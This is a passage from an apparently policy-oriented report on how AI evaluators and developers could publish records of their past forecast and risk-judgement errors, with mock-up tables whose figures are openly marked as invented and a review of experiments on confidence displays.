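Expert opinion can only partly establish whether an evaluator made an error. When Baig and colleagues asked safety researchers to judge proposals, the researchers' estimated agreement before discussion was 53%. It rose to 68% when the team kept only judgements that researchers felt strongly about after discussion, and to 77% when the team also dropped pairs with similar scores. An evaluator who disagreed with such a panel on a close case would not necessarily be wrong.

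Evaluators can still check the parts of a risk judgement that have outcomes. If a developer said that its safeguards would stop a certain kind of request, outside testers can try to get around them. If it said that a model could not complete a task, someone can try again with better tools. The record should list the remaining claims under "no outcome", because leaving them out would make the evaluator look more thoroughly tested than it is.

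### Formats for reports and confidence statements

People want error records both to hold organisations to account and to decide how far to rely on new claims, and these purposes call for different formats. For accountability, journalists, regulators and researchers need a full list of claims, with dates, methods and corrections, so they can find out who was wrong and what the organisation did about it. Readers deciding how far to trust a new claim need a short statement beside it about similar past claims. A full list can hold a developer to account even if ordinary readers never open it, but a long page of misses may put people off an evaluator that is still more accurate than any alternative.

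A table of earlier claims and outcomes seems best for accountability. The mock-up below shows an entry for one forecast. All its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim, March 2026 | The best public model will complete 40% of Test T by December 2026 (80% range: 30% to 50%) |
| Outcome | 58%, with the same harness and time limit |
| Error | −18 points: too slow, and outside the stated range |
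| Checked by | An outside tester |
| All settled forecasts since the first report | 9, of which 7 too slow and 2 too fast |
| Average error | −11 points |
| Average size of error | 13 points |
| Forecasts not settled | 4 open, 2 with no possible outcome |
| Change made | The evaluator now gives more weight to the latest year's trend |

Readers can see from the average error of −11 points that most of the typical 13-point miss runs in one direction. They should treat this pattern with caution, since a forecaster with no bias would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to two about 18% of the time. If the change in the last row worked, old errors will also overstate the bias in new forecasts, as they would for Todd's. An entry for a risk judgement would replace the error in points with "upheld", "reversed: too low", "reversed: too high" or "not checked". An entry for a measured score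 would give the old figure, the new figure and both set-ups.

A reader needs much less information to decide how much to rely on a forecast. The report might print "our last nine forecasts were 11 points too low on average" beside a new forecast of 50%. A chart of old forecasts against outcomes, like a central bank's vintage chart, would show the same pattern and when the errors occurred, but it would take up more space and be harder to read.

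A confidence statement has room for one line at most. When a model gives an answer with 90% confidence, the display could add that this version was right on 390 of 500 similar test questions it answered with that confidence, or 78%, with a margin of error of about four points (these figures are also invented). Someone who gets 65% of such questions right could conclude that the model is overconfident but still worth following. Twenty past answers would be too few to establish that. This line would probably be more useful than an overall accuracy figure or a general warning of overconfidence like the one Li and colleagues tested.

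Experiments support some of these choices, while others rest on practice in other fields.

| Format choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Counts such as "78 of 100" instead of percentages | Some experimental support, from Lai and Tan and from Cao and colleagues, though people did not get better at rejecting wrong answers |
| An error rate instead of an accuracy rate | One experiment, in which people accepted less wrong advice but could check the advice themselves |
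| The reader's own past errors beside the adviser's | Tse and colleagues' experiment, in which reliance fell mainly on the bad algorithm |
| Errors listed by date | McMahon and Rholes's experiment, which shows that timing strongly affects reliance, though not always for the better |
| Past accuracy at each confidence level | No direct test, but people in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned to use this relationship from feedback |
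| Signed errors | Inferred from statistics and from central banks' practice |
| A table of earlier claims and outcomes | Inferred from central banks' and weather services' practice |

None of the experiments used an AI evaluation report, and most tested decisions that people made within minutes, with small sums at stake. A policymaker who reads a system card has more time, more expertise and perhaps a stronger prior opinion of the company that wrote it.

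The display for confidence statements would be the easiest to test. In a trial lasting weeks, a developer could show it to only a random half of a group of users and count how often each half followed right and wrong answers to questions with known solutions. A comparable trial for risk judgements would have to wait for outcomes that may take years, so for now the case for publishing those records rests mainly on accountability.
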